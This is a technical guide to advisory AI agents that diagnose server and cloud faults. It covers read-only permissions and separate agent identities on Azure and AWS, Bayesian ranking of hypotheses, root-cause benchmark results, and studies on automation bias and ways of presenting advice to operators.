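Similar controls exist for Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent* describes giving Amazon's agent a read-only policy and no long-lived credentials. The customer can limit the policy to chosen namespaces (named sections of the cluster). Kubernetes' built-in "view" role also withholds stored secrets, because someone who can read a credential can often use it to gain write access elsewhere.

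Time and size limits reduce the harm a bad query can do. Red Hat's MCP server allows each command 30 seconds by default. Counting 12.5 million files could take longer, so the operator may have to raise the limit or have the agent examine one directory at a time. Designers should also test that the limit stops the command on the target machine, because closing an SSH connection doesn't always end the program it started. An agent that retries after a timeout could then leave several copies running.

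### An identity separate from the operator's

A low-privilege account protects the system only if the agent uses it. Red Hat's manual says that the MCP server connects "by using your account", though the procedure that follows creates the separate `mcp` user. According to PyPI's page for the early version, the program automatically uses any SSH keys already loaded in the operator's session when it runs directly on the workstation. An operator whose key opens every server in the company could therefore unintentionally give the agent the same access.

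Google's rule against standing, human-like credentials is meant to prevent this. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of a mistaken prompt bringing down Google's serving systems worldwide because the agent had inherited its developer's access. Google therefore requires each agent to have an identity that machines can distinguish from any person's. Systems can then reserve some actions for people, and investigators can trace each agent's actions back to it.

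A separate identity is useful to a small team as well. If an agent starts overloading a server, the operator can disable its account without losing access to the machine. The logs will also show whether the agent or the engineer on call read a customer's file. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS has begun selling a service, IAM for Agents, that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials.

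### How Azure and AWS separate reading from acting

Microsoft gives each Azure SRE Agent its own identity, which has no access until the customer assigns it resource groups (collections of related cloud resources). The customer then chooses either Reader, the default permission level, or Privileged, which adds permission to change the kinds of resources found in those groups. Separately, the agent's run mode determines whether it asks before acting, and the human users' roles determine who may approve.

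A Reader agent can still make changes by temporarily using a person's permissions. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* says that only a user with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve this, and that the agent returns to its own identity after the operation. This temporary access is much narrower than giving the agent a standing copy of the administrator's credentials.

Even at the Reader level, the agent can make some changes without borrowing permissions. At either level, it receives a role called Monitoring Contributor, which lets it close alerts and change monitoring settings. The role applies to the whole subscription, an Azure billing and management unit that can contain many resource groups. A Reader agent that misjudged a fault might therefore close the alert that would have prompted a person to investigate. Microsoft says that customers can remove whole resource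 groups from the agent but not individual permissions. Before deploying the agent, a team that requires strict read-only access should find out whether it can withdraw this role.

AWS's DevOps Agent could originally change almost nothing. AWS's *What's new* records that on August 25, 2026, the company added "directed actions", which are operations that an operator explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only actions are on by default, and actions that make changes are off. AWS's security page describes the agent's tools as unable to change resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases, but this is true only for customers who leave directed actions off. AWS relaunched the agent as AWS Ops Agent in December 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026).

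To allow changes, the customer registers a second role, separate from the one the agent uses to investigate. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, explains that this role sets only the maximum permissions. Each time an operator approves a change, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation and the resources involved. The operation must also be on AWS's list of supported actions. The agent refuses to delete resources such as servers or databases even if the role permits it and the operator approves.

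Takayama tried the feature on two simulated network faults. The agent could not fix the first, which required adding a firewall rule, because that operation was missing from AWS's list, even though the role allowed it. The second required a new network route, which the agent added after Takayama approved it, and the application recovered. The failed repair was inconvenient but reassuring, because it showed that AWS's list restricts the agent even when the role is broader.

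AWS also lets its agent write diagnostic code, in a feature that entered preview in July 2026. Each investigation runs in its own isolated virtual machine, and a proxy allows the code only read operations on the customer's AWS resources. AWS can therefore let the model write any code without relying on a second model to spot dangerous code. But the code runs on Amazon's virtual machine, not on the faulty server. In Red Hat's example, the agent could not run `df -i` on the server and would probably miss the cause unless the server was already reporting its inode count as a metric.

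Since August, customers have been able to extend the agent's read permissions to include starting searches in Athena, an AWS service for querying stored data, and decrypting data with the customer's keys. A search can cost money, and decryption can expose the customer's most sensitive records. Neither permission is needed to find out why a server is slow, so a team should grant them only when a particular investigation has stalled without them.

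## Forming and ranking hypotheses about a fault

An agent that can read logs and run checks still has to find the underlying cause of a fault, which is called root cause analysis. Different causes often produce the same symptom. The slow web server could have a memory leak, an unusual number of visitors, or a slow database that makes requests pile up.

### The diagnostic loop

The agent first collects symptoms, notes when each one began, and compares them with a period when the server was healthy. Without that comparison, an error that has appeared every night for a year can look like the cause of a new fault.

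Next, the agent lists possible causes and works out what evidence each would produce. If the new release leaks memory, memory use should climb steadily from the moment of the release, even at night when few people visit. If traffic is the cause, memory use should rise and fall with the number of requests. If the database is slow, its response time should have worsened before the web server's did.

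These predictions help the agent choose what to check next. A good check should give different results depending on the cause, without taking too long or putting too much load on the server. Comparing overnight memory use with overnight traffic would separate a leak from a surge in visitors. Searching for more out-of-memory errors would not help, because all three causes can produce them. After each result, the agent revises every hypothesis, including the one it ranked highest, and chooses another check.

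The agent can stop when no further check is likely to change its advice. How sure it needs to be depends on what the operator will do next. Weak evidence is enough to justify reading another log, but not restarting the server, which would clear its memory. If the available checks can't separate the remaining causes, the agent should say so and name the observation that would separate them.

### A worked example: "no space left on device"

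Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for revising hypotheses. Each cause has a prior, which is its probability before the new observation, and a likelihood, which is the probability of that observation if the cause is the true one. Multiply the two for each cause, then divide each product by the sum of all the products:

P(cause | observation) = P(observation | cause) × P(cause) / P(observation)

Suppose a program fails with the error "no space left on device", and the agent then checks disk usage and finds the disk half empty. The priors below are illustrative.

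| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of a half-empty disk | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disk | 70% | 0.01 | 0.0070 | 3% |
| Inode exhaustion (no room for more file records) | 15% | 0.9 | 0.1350 | 58% |
| Quota (a storage limit for one user or project) | 10% | 0.9 | 0.0900 | 39% |
| Deleted files still held open | 5% | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.2% |

Linux doesn't free a deleted file's space until every program using the file has closed it. Such files still count towards disk usage, so a half-empty disk is also strong evidence against deleted files being the cause. The likelihood for a full disk is 0.01 instead of zero because the agent might have checked the wrong filesystem, or a temporary file might have filled the disk and then disappeared.

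One observation has cut the probability of the leading hypothesis from 70% to 3%. An agent that kept relying on that hypothesis would tell the operator to delete large files, which would free gigabytes but hardly any inodes.

The best next step is an inode check with `df -i`, the command that revealed the fault in Red Hat's demonstration. A yes-or-no check gives the most information, one bit, when its two results are equally likely. If every check were perfectly reliable, the inode check would yield 0.98 bits, a quota check 0.96, a second look at disk usage 0.20, and a search for deleted files 0.02. The inode check is better than the quota check mainly because any account can run it in a moment, while reading another user's quota usually requires administrator rights.

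Suppose the inode and quota checks are each right 99% of the time. If `df -i` shows that the inodes have run out, the probability of inode exhaustion rises to 99%. If it shows plenty of free inodes, quota becomes the most likely cause, at 91%.

If the quota check also finds nothing wrong, the formula again ranks a full disk as the most likely cause, at 72%, even though the disk is half empty. Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of an unlisted cause, but two clean results had only a 4% chance under the four listed causes, so the agent should suspect that the true cause isn't on its list. For example, Linux gives the same error when a program tries to watch too many files for changes.

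In practice, the priors and likelihoods would come from past incidents or from the model's own estimates, which may be poor. Even rough numbers are useful, because the agent has to consider how well each observation fits every competing hypothesis.

### A single pass or a loop

In a single pass, a program selects the evidence by fixed rules and the model answers once. In a loop, the model chooses each check after seeing the result of the last. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 90 faults from eight public datasets. The faults affected microservice applications, which consist of many small services that call one another. Each method received the system's telemetry (metrics, logs and other records the system produces about itself) and ranked the components most likely to be at fault. The table shows how often each method's first choice was right.

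| Model | Single pass | Loop with database queries | Loop with Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60% | 71% | Not run |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76% | 79% | 86% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 58% | 64% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra, at higher reasoning effort | 82% | Not run | 87% |

Random guessing would score 5.5%, and the best purely statistical method scored 39%. The loops beat the single pass on every model, by 3 to 17 percentage points. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the database loop was also faster and cheaper than the single pass. It took 45 seconds and cost about 8 cents per fault, while the single pass took 64 seconds and cost 64 cents because it sent the model all the selected evidence at once.

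In one of the faults, an online shop's cart service began to fail because it could no longer reach the inventory service. Inventory reported no errors but stopped receiving requests. The database loop found refused connections in the cart's logs, checked inventory's traffic, and saw it fall from about 1,450 requests a minute to none. Two older agents with built-in procedures blamed the cart. One followed a procedure that never read the logs. The other traced the chain of calls, which doesn't include services that receive no calls.

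Five published agents of this older kind averaged between 16% and 53% on the mid-tier models. However, Bi and colleagues had to rebuild three of them from their papers and withheld the fault type that one of them normally receives with its alert, so the test conditions may account for some of the gap.

*EviRCA* (2026) takes the opposite view, that ordinary code should extract the evidence and the model should only do the final reasoning, because open exploration is costly and unstable. Bi and colleagues found such instability in repeat runs, but mainly with weaker models. With Codex, GPT-6 Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% on three runs over the same faults, while GPT-6.1 Sol stayed between 87% and 88%. Choosing the stronger model also helped far more than telling the weaker one to reason for longer.

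An earlier study, *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026), found little benefit from a loop. It tested six open models on 48,000 simulated failure scenarios in two microservice systems. An answer counted as correct if one of the model's top three hypotheses named both the right component and the right fault type. On the easier system, the best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, was correct in 36% of cases with a single pass and 35% with a loop. On the harder system, the figures were 7% with a single pass and 9% with a loop.

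The prompt in that study already contained every alert, so the tools could add little except a map of how the components were connected. Some models were also too small for long investigations. When a 4-billion-parameter model had to write a plan and then carry it out, 87% of its runs ended in an execution error. A loop should help when it can fetch new evidence and the model is strong enough to use it.

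A team should not expect 87% accuracy on its own servers. Bi and colleagues screened 542 candidate faults and rejected 194, including 56 with no visible evidence of the fault and 69 in which the period before the fault wasn't clean. Operators can't reject incidents for those reasons. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* reported scores below 50% for the leading models of the time on another set of incidents. The two tests use different faults, models and scoring, so the higher figure in October isn't evidence of progress.

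These scores are also a poor measure of whether an agent stops guessing when the evidence runs out. Bi and colleagues give a missing answer zero, the same as a wrong one, so an agent gains nothing by saying it doesn't know. Riddell and colleagues required three hypotheses every time, and they noticed models giving second and third hypotheses that the evidence didn't support. A test for an advisory agent should include faults that can't be diagnosed from the available evidence, and give credit to agents that say so.

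### How investigations go wrong

Riddell and colleagues sorted the reasoning failures they saw into 16 kinds and had GPT-5 label 3,073 investigations. Four kinds were the clearest warning signs of a wrong answer:

- fixing on one hypothesis early and neglecting the others
- repeating steps without making progress
- picking evidence arbitrarily
- keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts

When any of these was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. This may be partly because hard faults cause both confused reasoning and wrong answers.

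*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 investigations, with ten combinations of agent and model each run on the same 500 faults. With Qwen 3.5, first-choice accuracy ranged from 43% to 80% depending on the agent. One of the best agents reached 90% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers then read all 154 of that agent's failed investigations across the two models. The agent never compared the incident with a healthy period in 52% of its failures with Qwen and 26% of those with Sonnet. It took silence or missing data as a sign of health in 44% and 30%, respectively. It failed less often with Sonnet, but in 86% of those failures it misinterpreted the data, for example by confusing the service that made a call with the one that received it.

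Reminders can reduce some of these errors. Lu and colleagues built an add-on that shows the agent what data exists before its first query, gives it a list of common omissions, and makes it reconcile its answer with the evidence before finishing. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations they tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 points. In the one test they repeated five times, it rose from 43.5% to 52.5%. The add-on significantly reduced seven kinds of error, but it did not reduce misreadings of the data.

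Failed investigations also took more steps than successful ones. A harness could therefore treat an unusually long investigation as a warning and have the agent report what it has ruled out instead of continuing until it produces an answer.

### Right answers without enough evidence

An agent can name the right component without establishing why it failed. Lu and colleagues asked each agent to map how the fault had spread between services, then compared each map with one that people had checked. They scored the links from 0 to 1, penalising both missing and invented links. Even when agents named the right service, no combination averaged more than 0.67.

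In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the same problem more directly. They created 754 faults in two applications running on Kubernetes, recorded what the diagnostic tools would show for each, and listed the facts an agent would need to justify the correct diagnosis. Agents could gather those facts in any sensible order. The best of 11 models correctly named both the faulty component and the fault type in 78% of cases on one application and 68% on the other. GPT-5 gave the right answer without collecting all the necessary evidence in 33% and 29% of cases, respectively.

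These answers get full marks on a benchmark, but an operator needs the missing evidence to choose a repair. Suppose the agent correctly blames the web server but assumes a memory leak when the real problem is a wrong configuration setting. The operator might restart the server, see it run normally for an hour, and conclude the diagnosis was right.

### Several agents and the reporter's own theory

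Operators often have a theory about the fault. Someone who asks "why is the new release leaking memory?" has already named a cause, and the agent may look only for evidence that supports it. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, tested a way to use such a theory without relying on it too heavily. They studied software faults in driverless mining trucks at Volvo, where each investigation starts from a short ticket and a recording from the vehicle.

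The system first rewrites the ticket so that it contains only what the reporter observed. Four agents then investigate in separate sessions, each using different methods, and a fifth tests the reporter's theory. Each hypothesis must come with evidence against it or a statement that the agent found none. The system merges matching hypotheses, and a separate model rates them. Hypotheses that several agents reached independently move up the ranking.

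This group of agents included the file that engineers had fixed among its top three hypotheses for 10 of 12 past incidents. A single agent with the same model and tools did so for 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group's median cost per incident was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent.

In one incident, a truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp and, in some repeat runs, drove onto it. The reporter had noticed that the truck briefly went too fast and blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed that theory. An agent that never saw the theory found the actual cause: the truck searched for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, so going too fast had switched the search off. This hypothesis ranked only third, partly because no other agent had found it. In another incident, though, only the agent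 testing the reporter's theory produced a hypothesis that both expert reviewers considered fully correct, so discarding such theories would also be a mistake.

Most teams don't need five agents for this. One extra session, given the symptoms but not the operator's theory, would provide much of the benefit, as long as the harness removes only the theory. If it had also removed the observation that the truck went too fast, the agent could not have found the cause.

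Two engineers who knew the real fixes reviewed the group's top three hypotheses for every incident. One found a correct hypothesis in nine incidents and the other in four. An accuracy figure based on one person's judgement of written explanations could therefore be much too high or much too low.

### Checking stated confidence against outcomes

A model can attach a percentage to any hypothesis, but the percentage is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) explains that a model is well calibrated when about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. *ADMITBench* (2026) warns that confident but wrong advice can contribute to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice too readily. Poor calibration can also lead an operator to ignore correct advice because it sounds unsure.

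A model's stated confidence was almost useless in one test on faults in wireless networks. In *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026), 71% of the model's confidence values were exactly 0.95, whatever the difficulty of the case. The values scored 0.57 at separating cases that needed human review from those that didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also calculated a score from the validity of the evidence and the agreement between repeated runs and different models. That score varied much more, but it didn't predict correctness either, perhaps because several runs can agree on the same mistake.

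On more general questions, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence rose with accuracy but did not fall enough on harder tasks. Averages can also hide serious failures. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was slightly too cautious overall, but when a patient's details conflicted, it was right in only four of nine answers, with an average confidence of 73%. Nine answers are too few for a reliable rate, but the result is relevant here because conflicting evidence is also common in difficult server faults.

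Asking a model to grade its own hypothesis adds another bias. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it, whether or not it is correct. Seegers and colleagues used a separate model to judge hypotheses for a similar reason, but their ranking scores barely correlated with the experts' ratings across incidents (0.02). The ranking can suggest which hypothesis to check first, but its scores aren't probabilities.

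A team can check an agent's calibration by saving the confidence it states for each diagnosis and later recording the confirmed cause. If the agent was right in 35 of 50 diagnoses that it gave with 90% confidence, its accuracy at that level is about 70%, give or take 13 points. The team should also group the results by type of fault, because an agent may be reliable on full disks and poor on network problems. Confirmation has to come from evidence about the cause, so a symptom that disappears after a restart doesn't count, since a restart can temporarily hide many faults. Until a team has such records, the agent should describe its evidence in words and leave out the percentage.

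### Missing telemetry and stale documentation

A diagnosis can be consistent with everything the agent read and still be wrong. If a server's logging program crashes, the errors stop appearing, and an agent that reads only the logs may conclude that the server has recovered. The agent should check that the server is still sending data and receiving its usual number of requests before it treats the absence of errors as a sign of recovery.

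Models are also more likely to invent causes when they have little evidence. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tested models on short incident reports and found that they often made up plausible causes or repeated the symptom as if it were the cause. In one case, file uploads were failing because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which spreads requests across servers. The model blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem.

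Automated filtering can remove evidence. Seegers and colleagues have their system pick out unusual events from each recording before the agents begin. They acknowledge that a missing message, or a value that stays within its normal range, may never appear in the agents' summary. The agents can still search the full recording, but they need a reason to do so.

Old documentation causes a different problem, because it describes a system that has since changed. Suppose a manual says that the web server uses database A, but the team moved it to database B last month. The agent checks A, correctly finds it healthy, and wrongly rules out the database. An outdated internal wiki led to bad advice in this way at Amazon. The harness should show the agent the date of each document. The agent should use documents to suggest hypotheses, then confirm any important detail on the running system. In this example,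 the server's current configuration would show that it connects to B.

Sometimes the missing evidence can't be recovered. If the slow server began recording memory use only after this morning's release, nobody can tell whether memory use was already climbing before then. The agent should report that the release is a possible cause, explain why it can't say more, and suggest saving a copy of the server's memory before anyone restarts it.

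## Presenting a hypothesis so that the operator checks it

An advisory agent can't repair anything, so a wrong hypothesis does damage only if the operator acts on it without checking. Whether the operator checks depends partly on how and when the agent presents its advice.

### Four forms of advice on one fault

Suppose the team installed a new release on the web server at 09:00, and pages began to load slowly at 09:20. The real cause is the database, which began slowing down at 08:40. Requests waiting for the database pile up and use memory.

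An agent that gives evidence only would list what it found and leave the conclusion to the operator:

```
08:40  database response time starts to rise (12 ms then, 400 ms now)
08:45  web server memory starts to rise (41% then, 83% now)
09:00  new release installed
09:20  pages start to load slowly
Requests: about 1,200 a minute since 08:00, no change
```

The order of events points to the database, but a tired operator may miss this. The agent also influences the operator by choosing what to list. Without the first two lines, the display would point to the release instead.

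A single recommended cause is much quicker to read:

```
Likely cause: the 09:00 release leaks memory (83% used and rising)
Suggested action: roll back the release
```

This diagnosis is wrong, and nothing on the display would reveal the mistake. Rolling back the release also restarts the server, which clears the waiting requests. Pages would load quickly for a while, and the operator might conclude that the advice was right.

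The agent could instead list several causes, with the evidence for and against each:

```
Slow database
  For:      response time began to rise at 08:40, before anything else
  Against:  nothing found
Memory leak in the 09:00 release
  For:      memory at 83% and rising
  Against:  the rise began at 08:45, before the release
More visitors
  For:      nothing found
  Against:  requests steady at about 1,200 a minute
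Next check: list the database's longest-running queries
```

The screen still shows the memory leak hypothesis, but next to the fact that counts against it. The drawback is that the operator has more to read during an outage.

Finally, the agent could wait for the operator's own plan and comment on that. The operator might describe the plan, or type a rollback command without running it:

```
Your plan:   roll back the 09:00 release
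Problem:     memory began to rise at 08:45, before the release
Risk:        the rollback restarts the server and clears its memory
Check first: database response time, rising since 08:40
```

These comments deal only with the decision at hand. They are no help to an operator who has no plan yet.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Recommending a single cause is risky because of automation bias and anchoring. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives, so an operator who reads "the release leaks memory" may keep returning to the release even after seeing evidence against it.

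*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on automation bias with 2,784 participants, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 also describes. Crowdworkers were asked to check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. Half the participants only had to mark the wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them.

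Participants who had to supply the right figure missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no meaningful effect. Participants who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics did, although the researchers had measured attitudes for fewer than half of the sample.

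Extra work probably has the same effect at a terminal. If operators must explain each rejection in the agent's window, they will reject fewer hypotheses, including fewer wrong ones. A single keystroke should be enough to reject a hypothesis, and the team can ask for reasons after the incident. The type of error also mattered. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. An operator may likewise spot a wrong server name easily but miss a flaw in the reasoning about causes.

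The experiment is less informative about how often a professional would accept bad advice, because crowdworkers have little stake in the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The four studies in the survey that found no automation bias all tested experts on such tasks.

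Expertise doesn't remove the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, or about 7%, while correct advice fixed a wrong judgement in 29. The AI therefore did slightly more harm than good on this yes-or-no measure, even though it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. Operators also face yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to restart a server, so a team testing an agent should count how many correct decisions it overturns and how many wrong ones it corrects.

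The 7% figure includes assessments in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher. But no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same image.

Half the images came with a 10-second countdown. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments each. In those cases, the countdown raised the average error from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points, but with so few cases and such scattered errors, this could be chance. There is better evidence that the countdown made people rely on the AI more. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

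The 7% figure may not hold for server work, because an operator in doubt can run another command, while the pathologists had only the image. The effect of time pressure is more likely to apply, since operators often have to work quickly. During an urgent incident, the agent should show the evidence above the suspected cause.

### Showing the evidence instead of a verdict

Aviation researchers have compared similar designs. A status display reports the condition of the aircraft, and a command display tells the pilot what to do. Sarter and Schroeder tested both in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with ice forming on the aircraft. Accurate information helped the pilots with either display. Inaccurate information made them perform worse than pilots with no aid, especially with command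 displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. On a server, the timeline of events is like a status display, and "roll back the release" is like a command display.

Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) extends the idea with a proposal called evaluative AI. The person chooses which hypotheses to examine, and the system supplies evidence for and against each. The system may rule out unlikely options, but it doesn't have to recommend one.

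A year later, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the proposal in *Towards the New XAI*. They asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong on half of the 12 houses.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and the evidence on it | 74% | 18% |
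| The same evidence, with the answer hidden | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for and against every answer | 53% | 24% |

Hiding the AI's answer made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but it also made them reject good advice unless they could compare the evidence for all three prices. Comparing the evidence took no longer than reading a recommendation, but it failed when the evidence was misleading. For one house, the evidence favoured a medium price and all the participants chose it, but the true price was high.

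In these results, evidence on every answer cut agreement with wrong advice by about 21 percentage points compared with a single recommendation, but increased rejection of right advice by about 7. If those rates stayed the same, a recommendation would produce more correct answers once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. Some agents now exceed that on benchmark faults. But a wrong repair can do far more harm than a few minutes of extra checking, so the choice shouldn't depend on accuracy alone.

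A second test, reported in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), was less encouraging. In it, 375 people estimated how likely it was that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. One group had to click one button to see the evidence for a high income and another button to see the evidence against it. Only 63% of that group opened the evidence in every round. The group took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people who saw only a recommendation, and its estimates were no more accurate. An advisory agent should keep the strongest evidence on the screen, because busy operators may not open a hidden panel.

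In the latest test, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was similar with or without a recommendation, but people who saw one needed less evidence before they said yes. Participants who were better at the task were just as susceptible to this shift. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as people with no AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

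A lower standard of evidence isn't always worse. Participants in this experiment started out reluctant to say yes, and the recommendations only made them less reluctant. The same shift could lead a server operator to accept "memory leak" on thinner evidence and roll back a healthy release, but it could also lead an overcautious operator to act sooner on a real leak.

These experiments used small puzzles and mostly lay participants, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) cautions that the best kind of support depends on the task. For an unfamiliar server fault, the most defensible default is to show two or three possible causes, the evidence, and one check that would distinguish between them. Showing a single cause is reasonable for a routine fault that the agent has a good record of diagnosing, as long as the display includes the strongest evidence against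 that cause.

### Commenting on the operator's own plan

Software that comments on a person's plan is called a critiquing system. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) describes the basic sequence, in which the user proposes a decision and the system then reviews it, points out risks and suggests alternatives. In 1999, Guerlain and colleagues tested such a system with laboratory staff identifying antibodies in blood, and those who used it made fewer errors.

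A critiquing agent can help without knowing the full answer. In the web server example, it can point out that memory began to rise before the release even if it can't tell what is wrong with the database. The operator also forms a view before reading the agent's, so the agent can't anchor that initial view.

Operators can instead anchor on their own view. Le and colleagues describe studies in which radiologists who made their own decision first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even when the AI was more accurate. An agent that only comments on plans could meet the same resistance, especially from an operator who has already told colleagues their diagnosis. It should therefore start with a fact the operator can check, such as when memory use began to rise, rather than a rival diagnosis.

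Critiquing works best for commands that change state, because a plan to roll back or restart gives the agent something definite to review. Before the operator has a plan, a list of possible causes is more useful because it helps them decide what to look at. One agent can do both, switching to critique once the operator proposes a change.

### What engineers at Westermo found useful

Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, tests its devices automatically every night, and engineers search the logs to find out why a test failed. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) built two systems to help with this work. In one, a single agent did the whole investigation. In the other, a coordinating agent divided it among four specialists. Both systems used GPT-5.4 and had the same data and report format.

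The researchers used two real failures to develop the systems and two more to evaluate them. Six practitioners rated the reports and then discussed them for about 80 minutes. The researchers also ran each system 30 times on each evaluation failure, for a total of 120 runs.

The practitioners considered the log evidence one of the most useful parts of a report, even when they rejected the diagnosis. The evidence for a failure could be spread across several devices, and the report gave them a place to start looking. An engineer who thinks the agent has misread a relevant log entry can still use that entry. The suggested next steps also helped, partly because they showed how the agent had interpreted the failure.

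The reports could mislead in the same way. One practitioner worried that if the agent called something normal, "you might not even think about looking there". This is a form of automation bias in which people miss what the system fails to flag. An agent should therefore distinguish what it checked and found normal from what it did not check. Wrong timestamps also made some of the cited log entries hard to find.

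Practitioners found the confidence values hard to interpret and the lists of reasoning steps unnatural. They wanted shorter reports, with the less important sections hidden at first. They preferred to see the root cause first in meetings, but the evidence first when investigating a failure in the test software.

Using a group of agents instead of one brought no consistent benefit. Practitioners preferred the single agent's report on one failure and the group's report on the other, and most saw no systematic difference. The single agent took about 40 seconds and cost about 0.75 Swedish kronor per report, compared with about 130 seconds and 1.5 to 1.75 kronor for the group. The single agent also reached the same conclusion more consistently, though that conclusion could have been wrong. Jansson and colleagues had adapted the group's instructions from the single agent's, so a group designed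 from scratch might do better.

The study had no independently confirmed causes for the failures and didn't time engineers working without the agents, so it can't show that either system made diagnosis faster or more accurate. Its findings about evidence should still apply well to server work, because operators also search through scattered logs, though they work under more pressure than engineers whose failed overnight tests can wait until morning.

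### When to interrupt

A live agent has to decide whether a hypothesis is worth an interruption. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz showed how to make such decisions using expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Horvitz was dealing with uncertainty about whether a user wanted help, but the same reasoning applies to uncertainty about whether a hypothesis is right.

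Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is right, B the time it saves if it is right, and C the time it costs if it is wrong. Speaking up is worthwhile on average when the expected saving exceeds the expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a correct hypothesis would save the operator 10 minutes. If a wrong one only interrupts the operator for 2 minutes, showing a hypothesis saves time on average when its chance of being correct is above 2/12, or 17%. If a wrong one leads the operator to spend 20 minutes investigating the wrong cause, that threshold rises to 20/30, or 67%.

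The form of the advice therefore affects when the agent should speak. If the message includes a one-minute check that would expose a wrong hypothesis, a mistake wastes 3 minutes instead of 20, and the threshold for speaking falls to 23%. In the earlier "no space left on device" example, inode exhaustion had a probability of 58% after the first disk reading, which justifies suggesting `df -i` but not recommending a 20-minute repair.

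The formula works only if the probability matches the agent's actual record, and a model's stated confidence may not match it. The formula also treats each interruption separately, although an operator who has dismissed five bad suggestions will probably pay less attention to the sixth. An outage doesn't necessarily change the threshold. If every minute matters ten times as much, B and C both grow tenfold and the threshold stays the same.

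The agent also has options between interrupting the operator and staying silent. Horvitz describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. In manual mode, it could put a red check mark on its icon when it would otherwise have acted, and the user could hover over the icon to see what it would have done. A terminal agent could use a similar mark for hypotheses below the threshold. When LookOut couldn't work out the exact day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. An agent that can't identify the faulty query could similarly report only that the database has slowed down.

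When a suggestion appears also affects whether people read it. In a five-day study of 15 professional developers, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*) tested an assistant that offered unprompted advice on code quality. Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that appeared at natural breaks, such as just after a commit. They dismissed 62% of those that appeared mid-task, such as after they had declined one of the AI's edits. Timing may not explain the whole gap, since someone who has just rejected the AI's work may not want another suggestion from it.

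On a terminal, a natural break comes when a command finishes and the shell is ready for the next one. An agent can hold advice about code quality until then, but it has to warn about a dangerous command before the operator runs it.

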